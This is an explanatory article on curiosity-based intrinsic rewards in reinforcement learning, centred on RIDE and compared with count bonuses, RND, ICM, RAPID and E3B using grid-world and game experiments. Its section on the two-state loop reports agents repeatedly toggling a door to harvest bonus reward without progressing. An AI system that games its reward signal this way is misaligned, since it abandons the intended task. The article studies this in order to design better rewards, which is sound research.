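# Curiosity rewards based on environment dynamics, and how they can distract an agent from its task

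## What is a curiosity reward, and why would an agent need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is called the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. In many tasks this repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of time, and each such run is called an *episode*. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its *policy*. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called an *observation*, such as the current video frame.

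A policy is good if it earns a lot over time, not just at the next step. The usual measure is the *return*, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a weighted sum of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only r₁ counts. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that comes a hundred steps after r₁ adds about 0.37 to the return. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest possible expected return.

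The agent has to collect its own data, and Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this often limits how well it eventually performs. If it visits only a small part of the environment, it learns only about that part, but if it spends all its time exploring, it gives up rewards it already knows how to get.

### When reward is rare

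The *extrinsic* reward is the one the environment gives for the task itself. It is *dense* if nearly every action brings some feedback, as with a running game score, and *sparse* if it is zero at almost every step. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that crude exploration works well enough when rewards are dense. The standard example is the ε-greedy rule, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. Such exploration mostly fails when rewards are sparse.

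Suppose an agent must take n correct actions in a row to reach a goal, with seven actions to choose from at each step, and any wrong choice makes the attempt fail. An agent acting at random succeeds with probability (1/7)ⁿ, so it needs 7ⁿ attempts on average. That is 16,807 attempts for n = 5 and about 282 million for n = 10. In 100 million steps, the agent could make ten million attempts at the ten-step version, with less than a 4% chance of succeeding even once. Until it succeeds, every return is zero, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for favoring one action over another.

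Real tasks are easier than this in that an agent can usually undo a wrong turn and reach the goal by more than one route, but they are also much longer. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a task in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom, where the agent walks through nine connected rooms to find a vest. The only reward is +1 for finding the vest. A3C, a standard learning algorithm, scored 0% with ε-greedy exploration when the agent started in a room 270 steps from the vest.

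A designer could write a denser reward by hand, for example by rewarding the agent for each step towards the vest. But Aubret and colleagues observe that this requires computing the shortest path to the goal, which would already solve the navigation problem.

### Adding a bonus

The alternative is an *intrinsic* reward, or bonus: an extra reward that the agent's own training system computes from what the agent experiences, without knowing what the task is. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, write the combined reward at each step as

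r = rᵉ + ω rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic reward, and ω the *bonus coefficient*. "Curiosity reward" is a loose name for such bonuses. Some authors keep it for the ones that involve prediction, which come up below.

Suppose the agent in the ten-step sequence gets a small bonus whenever it reaches a state it has not seen before, and that wrong actions all lead to the same dead end, which soon stops being new. The agent is now rewarded for the first correct action without having to complete the sequence, and it finds that action after about seven tries. Once it has learned to repeat that action, it needs about seven more tries to find the second, and likewise for each later one. A sequence of n steps then takes roughly 7n attempts instead of 7ⁿ, or 70 instead of 282 million for ten steps. This estimate leaves out the time that learning takes, and it depends heavily on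 there being something new at each step.

That last condition can fail. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros with a curiosity bonus and no extrinsic reward, and it got through more than 30% of the level. It could not get past a pit at the 38% mark, because jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent falls in and dies whether it gets the sequence nearly right or badly wrong, so it never gets any evidence that there is something on the other side.

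The coefficient ω also has to be chosen carefully, because bonuses differ greatly in size. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried values from 0.001 to 1 for each method they compared. The best value was 0.005 for a bonus based on visit counts and 0.1 for two bonuses based on prediction error. Prediction errors also change in size during training, so Burda and colleagues divide theirs by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

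### Counts, random networks and prediction errors

The simplest bonus pays for rarely visited states. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the training system sets

rⁱ = 1/n(s)  or  rⁱ = 1/√n(s)

so that a first visit pays 1 and, under the second formula, a hundredth visit pays 0.1. This works when the states are few enough to list in a table. With images as input it breaks down, since almost no image comes up twice. *Pseudo-counts* are one repair: a statistical model estimates how common observations of a given kind have been, and the training system derives a count from that estimate, so a state can have a positive count without a previous visit if the agent has seen similar ones.

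Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, gets at novelty without any counting. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x), an *embedding*. The second, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent collects, and its job is to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

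rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f̂(x) is the predictor's output, and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The target's output is arbitrary, but the predictor's error is useful because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the digit's share of the training data rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that received only the RND bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. Their best agent, which also received the game's own reward, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

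The third bonus comes from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues. It rewards the agent when the consequences of its action are hard to predict. Predicting the next image pixel by pixel would be a poor way to measure this. In their example, an agent looks at leaves in a breeze. Its prediction error stays high because nobody can predict where each leaf will go, yet the leaves make no difference to the agent. Pathak and colleagues wanted the prediction to cover only things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as another driver's car.

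ICM has three parts for this purpose. Write s for the state before an action a, and s′ for the state after it.

1. An embedding network turns each state into a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* takes φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action led from one to the other. Training adjusts the embedding along with the inverse model, so the embedding comes to carry the information that helps identify the action. The leaves do not help, and there is no pressure to encode them.
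3. A *forward model* takes φ(s) and a, and predicts the next embedding. Its prediction is φ̂(s′).

The bonus is the forward model's error,

rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η is a scaling factor. All three networks train while the agent explores, on a weighted sum of the two models' losses, with 0.8 of the weight on the inverse model and 0.2 on the forward model. The inverse model is doing essential work here. If only the forward loss shaped the embedding, the networks could bring the error to zero by giving every state the same embedding.

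A3C with ICM scored 100% on the VizDoom task where plain A3C scored 0%. When the agent started farther away, 350 steps from the vest, it reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, though Pathak and colleagues ran each method only three times. They also replaced the curiosity bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents found the vest, so the gain did not come simply from adding variation to the reward.

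All of these bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience. This is desirable up to a point, because the extrinsic reward then determines the agent's behavior by the end of training. But Yuan considers it a weakness that the incentive to explore can run out too early, as happened in the Mario experiments. An agent trained by curiosity on Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training, but only 98 after more curiosity training on Level 3 itself. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard spot and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward of any kind and its policy slowly deteriorated.

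Two related quantities are *information gain* and *empowerment*. Information gain rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about how the environment works. Empowerment measures how much the agent's next few actions could influence the state it ends up in, and is defined as the greatest possible mutual information between those actions and that state.

### Bonuses based on dynamics

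The *dynamics* of an environment are the rule that determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and the action. Count and RND bonuses do not involve the dynamics, because the training system can compute either from a single observation, regardless of how the agent got there. ICM's bonus depends on the whole transition, meaning the state before, the action and the state after, so two agents that reach the same state by different actions can receive different bonuses. RIDE's bonus also depends on the transition. RIDE learns an embedding the same way ICM does, but it rewards the agent for the distance between the embeddings before and after an action, whether or not the forward model predicted the change.

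Rewarding an agent through a model of its environment is much older than deep learning. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". His system added a curiosity term to the external reward, much as in the formula above. An earlier version, from a paper on curiosity and boredom published the same year, rewarded the controller whenever the predictor was wrong. The reward was meant to shrink as the predictor improved, so that the controller would get "bored" and move on. But where the environment is truly random, the predictor never improves and the controller can get stuck on the noise, a difficulty later named the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber therefore switched to rewarding *improvement* in the predictor's reliability. In a test world with 100 states and partly random reactions,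 the error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

That test measured the quality of the predictor, not success at a task. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) reports that in other experiments, curiosity rewards had also sped up the collection of external reward.

ICM went back to the first version, which rewards prediction error. Pathak and colleagues knew of the argument for rewarding improvement in prediction instead, but in 2017 they saw no computationally feasible way to measure it, so they tried to keep unpredictable clutter out of the embedding. Both approaches are still in use. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of exploration in a simulated zebrafish, implements ICM with the same 0.8 and 0.2 weights, alongside a learning-progress bonus that uses a slowly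 updated copy of the forward model.

### MiniGrid, and mazes that change

Much of the evidence on these bonuses comes from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds described in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023). Each tile in a grid is either empty or holds one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. Toggling opens a door directly in front of the agent. By default, the agent sees a seven-by-seven square of tiles in the direction it faces, and it cannot see through walls or closed doors.

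The reward is sparse. According to the Farama Foundation's official *Key Corridor* documentation page, an agent gets 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a limit of 270 steps, an agent that finishes in 27 gets 0.91, and one that finishes on the last step gets 0.1. In Key Corridor, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and the key is in another room. MultiRoom is a chain of rooms joined by doors, with the goal in the farthest one. Task names give the size, so MultiRoomN12S10 has twelve rooms, each at most ten tiles across. In the Obstructed Maze tasks, the keys are inside boxes and balls block the doors. The agent gets no reward for finding a key or opening a door in any of these tasks.

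Most MiniGrid tasks are also *procedurally generated*, which means the program builds a new layout for every episode. Montezuma's Revenge and the VizDoom task are fixed environments, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel call "singleton" environments. The agent faces the same rooms every time and can gradually learn its way around them. When the maze changes every episode, the agent must learn something that also works in layouts it has never seen.

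Count bonuses work especially poorly when states rarely repeat. For example, a layout with six doors, each in one of MiniGrid's six colours, can be coloured in 46,656 ways. A table that counts visits to full states treats each colouring as a different place, even if the colours have no bearing on the task. Nearly every state the agent reaches is then new and has the same bonus of 1, so the bonus gives the agent almost no direction.

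Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the effect by training agents on a ten-room maze with no extrinsic reward. When the maze stayed the same, the agents with count and RND bonuses reached the ninth room and the ICM agent reached the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, the count agent reached the fourth room, the RND agent the third and the ICM agent the second. They also tested agents with extrinsic reward on one of the Obstructed Maze tasks. The count agent, the RND agent and an agent with no bonus all solved a single fixed copy of the maze, but none of them solved the version with a new maze each episode.

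## How does RIDE compute its reward?

RIDE stands for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, and Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed it for mazes that change from one episode to the next. Its bonus, the *impact reward*, depends on how far an action moves the embedding of what the agent sees. The bonus is smaller when the agent returns to a state it has already visited in the same episode:

rⁱ = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

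Here φ(s) and φ(s′) are the embeddings of the states before and after the action. N(s′) is the *episodic count*, the number of times the agent has visited s′ this episode, including the current visit. It is 1 on the first visit in an episode.

### From one action to one reward

Suppose the agent opens a door, and suppose for simplicity that an embedding has only two numbers.

1. The embedding network turns the observation before the action into φ(s) = (0.2, 0.5) and the observation after it into φ(s′) = (0.5, 0.9).
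2. The training system computes the distance between them. The two numbers changed by 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
3. It looks up the episodic count of the new state. If this is the agent's fourth visit, it divides by √4, which leaves 0.25. On a first visit the bonus would have stayed at 0.5.
4. It multiplies the result by the bonus coefficient ω. With ω = 0.1, that gives 0.025.
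5. It adds the extrinsic reward, which is zero here, so the agent's total reward is 0.025.
6. It updates the networks.

RIDE performs the last step in batches. Raileanu and Rocktäschel built RIDE on IMPALA, a learning algorithm in which many copies of the agent act in parallel, and each update used 32 stretches of experience, each 100 steps long.

An action that leaves the observation unchanged, such as walking into a wall, produces the same embedding twice and earns exactly zero.

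### What trains the embedding

Each update reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

ω₁ L_RL(policy) + ω₂ L_fwd(forward model, embedding) + ω₃ L_inv(inverse model, embedding)

The parentheses list the networks that each loss adjusts. L_RL is IMPALA's loss and the only one that includes rewards. The other two come from ICM. L_fwd is the forward model's squared error, and L_inv is −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability the inverse model assigned to the action the agent took.

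Raileanu and Rocktäschel do not train the embedding φ with L_RL, because training could then raise the bonus without changing what the agent does. For example, multiplying every embedding by ten would also multiply every distance by ten. The policy processes observations through a separate network and never uses φ.

The forward and inverse losses still don't fully determine the scale of the embedding. If every embedding grows by a factor of c and the two models adjust to match, the inverse loss stays the same and the forward loss grows by a factor of c². So the forward loss pushes distances down, while the inverse loss keeps consecutive states far enough apart to tell which action came between them. The typical distance depends on the balance between the two losses, so a good value of ω for one setup may be poor for another. Raileanu and Rocktäschel used 0.1 for Key Corridor and the easier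 MultiRoom tasks, and 0.5 for Obstructed Maze and the MultiRoom tasks with larger rooms. For the second group, they also doubled the *entropy coefficient* from 0.0005 to 0.001. This coefficient weights a term in L_RL that encourages the policy to keep some randomness in its choice of actions.

Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt RIDE on a different learning algorithm, PPO, and chose ω = 0.05 after a search on a small MultiRoom task. They also found that the bonus is sensitive to the networks that compute it. With simpler networks, which cut the number of adjustable weights from about 56,000 to 39,000, RIDE learned two easy MultiRoom tasks slightly faster, but it took longer on Key Corridor and no longer solved MultiRoomN7S8 or Obstructed Maze within the training budget. The released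 RIDE code also seems to use larger networks than its paper describes, they noted, so someone who works only from the paper may build a weaker version.

### Change instead of surprise

ICM uses the same embedding but bases its bonus on the forward model's error. If the forward model in the door example predicted (0.5, 0.8) and the actual embedding was (0.5, 0.9), the error would be 0.1, and ICM's bonus would be proportional to its square, 0.01. After the agent has opened a few hundred doors, the prediction may be perfect, and ICM then gives no bonus. RIDE still gives 0.5, before scaling, the first time the agent opens the door in an episode. For a small change that the forward model cannot predict, ICM can give a larger bonus than RIDE. RIDE uses the forward model only to help shape the embedding.

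RIDE's bonus therefore does not fade as the forward model improves. It could vanish only if consecutive states had the same embedding, which would leave the inverse model unable to identify the action. The episodic count does not shrink the bonus over training either, because it resets every episode. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tracked the average bonus over 100 million steps on MultiRoomN12S10. The bonuses from count, RND and ICM fell to very low values early on, while RIDE's was still higher than theirs at the end.

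A lasting bonus may keep an agent from learning the policy that earns the most extrinsic reward, because the agent can still collect the bonus for opening a door or picking up a key after it has explored everything. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem "asymptotic inconsistency" and mentions RIDE's division by visit counts as a response to it. The response is weak because the counts reset every episode, so the agent still gets the full bonus the first time it opens a door in each episode, however long it has trained.

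Because the count restarts each episode, RIDE also keeps no record of where the agent went in earlier episodes. Raileanu and Rocktäschel wrote that RIDE combines novelty within an episode with novelty across training. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, classify it as purely episodic, which fits the formula better. In their example of how this can hurt, an agent faces M corridors of equal length, only one of which ends in a reward, and has time to walk down one per episode. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor, so the agent's chance of settling on the right one is 1/M. A count kept across all of training would gradually reduce the bonus in a corridor the agent kept visiting, which would lead it to try another.

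A lifetime count can mislead the agent, though, when the maze changes every episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu compared lifetime and episodic counts on a six-room maze with lava for walls, using the agent's position as the state. In a single fixed maze, the average return was 0.99 with the lifetime count and 0.83 with the episodic one. With a new maze each episode, it was 0.00 with the lifetime count and 0.87 with the episodic one.

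### The two-state loop

Without the episodic count, an agent could keep earning reward by undoing and redoing the same change. Suppose the views of a door when open and when closed have embeddings a distance d apart. An agent that toggles the door for 100 steps earns d each time, or 100d in total. Raileanu and Rocktäschel added the count to prevent this.

With the count, the k-th arrival in either state pays d/√k. A hundred steps contain 50 arrivals in each state, so the total is

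2d (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√50) ≈ 25.5d

The loop has lost about three quarters of its value, but even the hundredth step still pays 0.14d.

An agent that spends the same 100 steps walking through 100 new states has a count of 1 at every step, so if each step moves the embedding by x, the agent earns 100x. This equals the loop's 25.5d when x ≈ 0.255d. Exploring therefore earns more bonus than the loop if a typical step into new territory changes the embedding by more than about a quarter as much as toggling the door does. Without the count, a typical step would have to change the embedding by more than toggling the door does.

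The break-even point also depends on the discount factor, the episode length and the number of states in the loop. A discount factor of 0.99 raises it to about 0.29d, because early rewards count more and the loop's rewards are largest at the start. Longer episodes favor exploration, since the explorer's total grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the loop's grows roughly with the square root. Over 240 steps, the limit in MultiRoomN12S10, the break-even point is about 0.17d, provided that the agent does not run out of new states. Loops through more states raise the break-even point: an agent that circles through ten states, each a distance d from the next, visits each of them ten times in 100 steps and earns about 50d, so the break-even point is 0.5d.

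Under *BeBold*'s stricter rule, the agent gets a bonus only for its first visit to a state in each episode. Applied to RIDE, this rule would limit the total bonus from the two-state loop to 2d, however long the loop went on, and lower the threshold for 100 steps to 0.02d.

### Taking the formula apart

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested whether agents actually loop to collect this reward by training RIDE without the episodic count on MultiRoomN12S10. The trained agent went back and forth between two states, and it never visited more than about ten different states per episode during training. The full version visited more states as training went on and ended at around 100, passing through each one once on its way to the goal.

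On easier tasks, RIDE without the count could still succeed, though it needed more training. Raileanu and Rocktäschel attribute this success to the entropy term, which keeps the agent choosing some actions at random. These actions occasionally take the agent out of the loop, and if it then reaches the goal, it has an extrinsic reward to learn from. With the entropy term also removed, the agent either settled on a poor policy or failed completely.

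Later results differ on how much RIDE needs the count. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel co-wrote, removed the count and found that RIDE failed to learn at all on the MiniGrid task they highlight, with similar results on others. They concluded that the count, which earlier papers had presented as a heuristic, was essential. Andres and colleagues saw a milder effect. Their results below show how many million training steps RIDE needed to reach the best achievable average return, over three runs per setting.

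| Task | No count | Divided by √count | First visit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoomN7S4 | 4.71 | 2.49 | 3.17 |
| MultiRoomN10S4 | 5.29 | 2.27 | 3.27 |
| MultiRoomN7S8 | not within 30 | 4.00 | 1.95 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 11.44 | 6.63 | 5.13 |
| ObstructedMaze2Dlh | 39.68 | 30.88 | 32.14 |

The count helped on every task, but RIDE failed without it only on MultiRoomN7S8. The learning algorithm may explain part of the disagreement, since Andres and colleagues used PPO and both of the other groups used IMPALA. The stricter first-visit rule was faster than RIDE's own rule on two tasks and slower on three. With only three runs each, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that almost eliminating the loop is always better than weakening it.

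The episodic count is also not enough on its own. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents with a bonus that used the count term without the distance, and these agents solved none of the tasks. That bonus gives an agent the same reward for turning to face a new stretch of wall as for opening a door for the first time, because only the distance makes some new states worth more than others.

Two other variants failed. In one, Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the distance between raw observations instead of embeddings, and the agent solved none of the tasks. A MiniGrid observation has 147 numbers, three for each of the 49 tiles in view, which encode the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open. A likely reason is that turning on the spot replaces most of the view, while opening a door may change only a few of the numbers, so the agent can get a larger bonus for spinning than for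 opening doors. The type and colour numbers are also just labels, so the gap between two of them doesn't measure how different the objects are. In the other variant, the policy and the bonus shared one embedding, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel also found ineffective.

### When are two states the same?

The formula does not specify when two moments in an episode count as the same state, so the program needs a rule for this to compute N(s′). In the MiniGrid experiments, according to the 2022 paper by Henaff and colleagues, RIDE kept a table of every observation from the current episode and counted exact matches. Zhang and colleagues add that RIDE uses the agent's partial observation in place of the true state of the maze. Each "state" in the count is therefore a view of seven by seven tiles, and two views are the same only if all 147 numbers match.

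As a result, an agent that turns around on one tile can pass through four different states without leaving it. If two corners in different rooms look identical, the second counts as a revisit even though the agent has never been there. If anything in view changes colour, the view becomes a new state with a count of 1.

In that last case, the count can have no effect at all. Henaff and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose camera picks up moving trees outside the window, a clock or a television. No two of its images are the same, so every count stays at 1 and RIDE's formula reduces to the plain distance, under which an agent in the two-state loop earns the full 100d again. They saw the problem in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, where each observation includes a counter of elapsed time. They tested NovelD, a later version of *BeBold* that also relies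 on exact matches, on these tasks, and it performed poorly.

One way around this is to count something simpler than the whole observation. MiniHack's RIDE baseline counts the agent's position on the map. An agent that opens and closes a door stays on the same tile, so all 100 steps add to a single count, and the loop earns about 18.6d instead of 25.5d. Position counts alone can also work better than view counts alone did in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's test. The episodic bonus that scored 0.87 in the changing lava maze used only position counts, although it followed the first-visit rule and the maze differed from the one in their test.

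But position is a poor choice when the task is not mainly navigation. In the 2022 experiments, NovelD with position counts did very well on nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. When Henaff and colleagues had NovelD count the game's text messages instead, such as the one that appears when the agent finds a key, it did very well on the skill tasks and poorly on navigation.

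The embedding distance can similarly be computed from either the agent's own view or a map of the whole grid. Turning moves nearly everything in the agent's own view, but on the map it changes only the direction in which the agent's symbol points. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) tried both inputs for RIDE's bonus and both for the policy, and reported the best of the four combinations for each task.

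## How well does RIDE explore, and has the result held up?

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE against four other agents. Three used older bonuses (a lifetime count, RND and ICM), and the fourth, plain IMPALA, had no intrinsic reward and explored only because the entropy term kept its actions partly random. All five learned with IMPALA and used the same policy network, so they differed only in the bonus. Each agent trained five times per task with different random seeds, for about 100 million steps on the hardest tasks. The score was the average extrinsic return over the latest 100 episodes.

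### The 2020 experiments

The main tasks were MultiRoom mazes of several sizes, KeyCorridorS3R3 and ObstructedMaze2Dlh, each with a new layout in every episode. Plain IMPALA learned none of them. The older bonuses worked on some of the easier tasks, but RIDE needed fewer steps on every task, and its lead was larger on harder tasks. On the hardest tasks, only RIDE earned any extrinsic reward. After 100 million steps on MultiRoomN12S10, the RIDE agent was reaching the goal in the farthest room. The count agent had explored about half of the maze, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms.

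Much of the difficulty came from the changing layouts, since even plain IMPALA, which learns only from extrinsic reward, solved the fixed copy of the Obstructed Maze. It must have reached the goal by chance often enough to learn from it. The 2020 results therefore give little evidence of how much RIDE helps in environments that stay the same.

A lucky success can abruptly change an agent's policy, which makes it hard to tell good exploration from luck. The test in the ten-room maze avoids this problem by giving no extrinsic reward. After 50 million steps of training, with 200 steps per episode, RIDE reached all ten rooms whether or not the maze changed. The count and RND agents came close in the fixed maze, but in the changing maze none of the older bonuses got an agent past the fourth room. An agent that acted at random never left the first room.

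RIDE's advantage was absent in an easier test of generalization. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents on a seven-room maze whose walls and goal took one of four colours in each episode, then tested them with two new colours. RIDE and the count bonus both scored 0.77, RND 0.76, ICM 0.73 and plain IMPALA zero. These scores come from the best of five runs for each method, which overstates ICM's usual performance, since only one of its five runs learned the best policy in training.

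In VizDoom, where the agent sees images and the map is fixed, RIDE did as well as ICM, and the other three agents failed after the same amount of training. The first level of Super Mario Bros was a poor test of exploration, since IMPALA without a bonus did about as well as the agents with one.

The comparison was also uneven because only RIDE's bonus included the episodic count. RIDE's advantage could have come from the embedding distance, the count or the combination. Raileanu and Rocktäschel showed that RIDE performs worse when either part is removed, but they did not try dividing the RND or ICM bonus by the same count.

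### Ranking whole episodes

Zha, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Rank the Episodes*, took a different approach, with no embedding and no model of the dynamics. Their method, RAPID, gives each finished episode a score:

S = w₀ S_ext + w₁ S_local + w₂ S_global

S_ext is the episode's total extrinsic reward. S_local is the number of distinct states in the episode divided by the total number of states, so an agent that passes through 35 distinct states in 140 steps gets 0.25. S_global is the average of 1/√N(s) over the episode, where N(s) counts visits over the whole of training. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ balance the three scores. RAPID stores 10,000 state-action pairs from the highest-scoring episodes and trains the policy to imitate them, while also training it by ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO.

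On MultiRoomN7S8, RAPID needed at most a tenth as many steps as RIDE. On KeyCorridorS4R3, a larger version of the Key Corridor task, RAPID was the only method tested that found the goal within 20 million steps. The local score mattered most in the largest maze, MultiRoomN12S10. Removing it lowered the return from 0.644 to 0.001, while removing the global score lowered the return only to 0.633.

Imitation was just as important. When Zha and colleagues gave the agent the episode's score as a reward and removed the stored examples, the agent earned nothing on any MultiRoom task. This is similar to the 2020 finding that an agent whose bonus used only episodic counts solved nothing. Variety within an episode can apparently identify good exploration, but it is a weak reward signal. RAPID gets around this by reusing each good episode many times.

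RAPID and RIDE differ in how the agent learns as well as in what they reward, so RAPID's win does not show that RIDE's bonus is a bad one. Zha and colleagues found that, during training on MultiRoomN12S10 without extrinsic reward, RIDE indirectly increased the share of distinct states in its episodes, which is the quantity that RAPID scores.

### The same count for every bonus

Andres and colleagues made the comparison that was missing in 2020 by running all four bonuses on PPO with the same policy network, both with and without division by the square root of the episodic count. The table gives the millions of steps each agent needed to reach the best achievable average return, first without the episodic count and then with it. "Fail" means that the agent did not reach that return within 20 million steps on the first two tasks, 30 million on the next two, or 50 million on the last.

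| Task | Lifetime count | RND | ICM | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoomN7S4 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 3.83 / 1.41 | 2.67 / 3.25 | 4.71 / 2.49 |
| MultiRoomN10S4 | 1.87 / 1.55 | 7.84 / 1.72 | fail / 1.68 | 5.29 / 2.27 |
| MultiRoomN7S8 | fail / 2.77 | fail / 3.60 | fail / fail | fail / 4.00 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | fail / 3.99 | 10.83 / 4.31 | 8.02 / 5.32 | 11.44 / 6.63 |
| ObstructedMaze2Dlh | fail / 33.17 | fail / 18.54 | 34.04 / 19.05 | 39.68 / 30.88 |

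The 2020 comparison corresponds to RIDE's second number and the other methods' first numbers. By those numbers, only RIDE solves all five tasks. When every bonus has the episodic count, RND is faster than RIDE on all five tasks, the lifetime count is faster on four, and ICM is faster on three but fails on MultiRoomN7S8. Andres and colleagues suspect that RIDE keeps the agent trying all its actions for longer, which would waste time in MultiRoom, where picking up, dropping and "done" are useless.

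These results suggest that the episodic count contributed more to RIDE's 2020 results than the impact term did. The count still needs to be combined with a term that makes some new states worth more than others, but the embedding distance is only one option. Multiplying the episodic term by a lifetime count solved all five tasks without a learned embedding.

The ranking is tentative. Andres and colleagues ran each setting only three times. Their ω for RIDE was a tenth of the 2020 value for MultiRoomN7S8 and the Obstructed Maze, though with a different learning algorithm. With a constant ω, RIDE solved Key Corridor in 6.63 million steps. When the training system lowered ω whenever the intrinsic return fell below its recent average, RIDE needed 4.70 million, close to RND's 4.31 million. The study did not include MultiRoomN10S10 or MultiRoomN12S10, so it does not show whether the older bonuses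 would catch up with RIDE in the largest mazes.

### When no state repeats

MiniHack's clock makes nearly every observation unique, even when the agent returns to the same tile, so the episodic count stays at 1 and doesn't reduce RIDE's bonus. NovelD, which also relies on exact matches between observations, failed on 14 of the 16 MiniHack tasks that Henaff and colleagues used in 2022.

RIDE still failed when its count excluded the clock. Henaff and colleagues tested it with counts of positions and, separately, of game messages, on one navigation task and one task that required using a magical object. They tried six values of ω with three runs each, and no run earned a positive return. NovelD did well on navigation tasks with the same position counts, so RIDE's distance term seems to be the problem.

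The cause may also be the tuning. Henaff and colleagues kept MiniHack's default loss weights of 1.0 for the forward model and 0.1 for the inverse model, and the forward loss tends to shrink embedding distances. On VizDoom, they found that RIDE was quite sensitive to these weights. With the 2020 paper's values of 0.5 and 0.8, RIDE solved both sparse versions of the task.

Their own method, Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses (E3B), replaces both the table of counts and the distance between consecutive embeddings. The bonus for a state s is

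b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)  with  C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier states sᵢ in the same episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that ensures C has an inverse. The matrix C records which directions the earlier embeddings point in and how often. The rarer the direction of a state's embedding, the larger its bonus.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and λ = 0.1, the value used on MiniHack. Suppose also that the agent has already seen nine states with the embedding (1, 0).

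1. C has 9.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹ has about 0.11 and 10 on its diagonal.
2. A tenth state with the embedding (1, 0) earns 0.11.
3. A state with the embedding (1, 0.05) earns about 0.11 + 0.05² × 10, or 0.13. A table of exact matches would treat this state as entirely new.
4. A state with the embedding (0, 1) earns 10.

If every state had its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that state and 0 for all others, C would hold the visit counts, and the bonus for a familiar state would be roughly 1 divided by its count. E3B therefore extends episodic counting to states that are similar but not identical. Its bonus also shrinks faster with repeated visits than RIDE's does. On the tenth visit, the bonus is about a tenth of its first-visit value under a 1/N rule, and about a third under RIDE's 1/√N.

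E3B handles the clock through its embedding, which it trains only with an inverse model. Knowing the time rarely helps to identify the agent's action, so this training does little to make the embedding encode it, and two views that differ only in the time can have almost the same embedding. E3B did significantly worse when Henaff and colleagues used a random embedding or the policy's own embedding. It also did worse when C covered all of training.

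E3B clearly outperformed plain IMPALA, RND, ICM, RIDE and every version of NovelD across the 16 MiniHack tasks, with five runs of 50 million steps each. No method made progress on the seven skill tasks until Henaff and colleagues removed irrelevant actions from the full set of 78. E3B keeps RIDE's inverse model and its focus on the current episode, but it does not reward the agent for the size of each change. Its success is further evidence that the impact term can be replaced.

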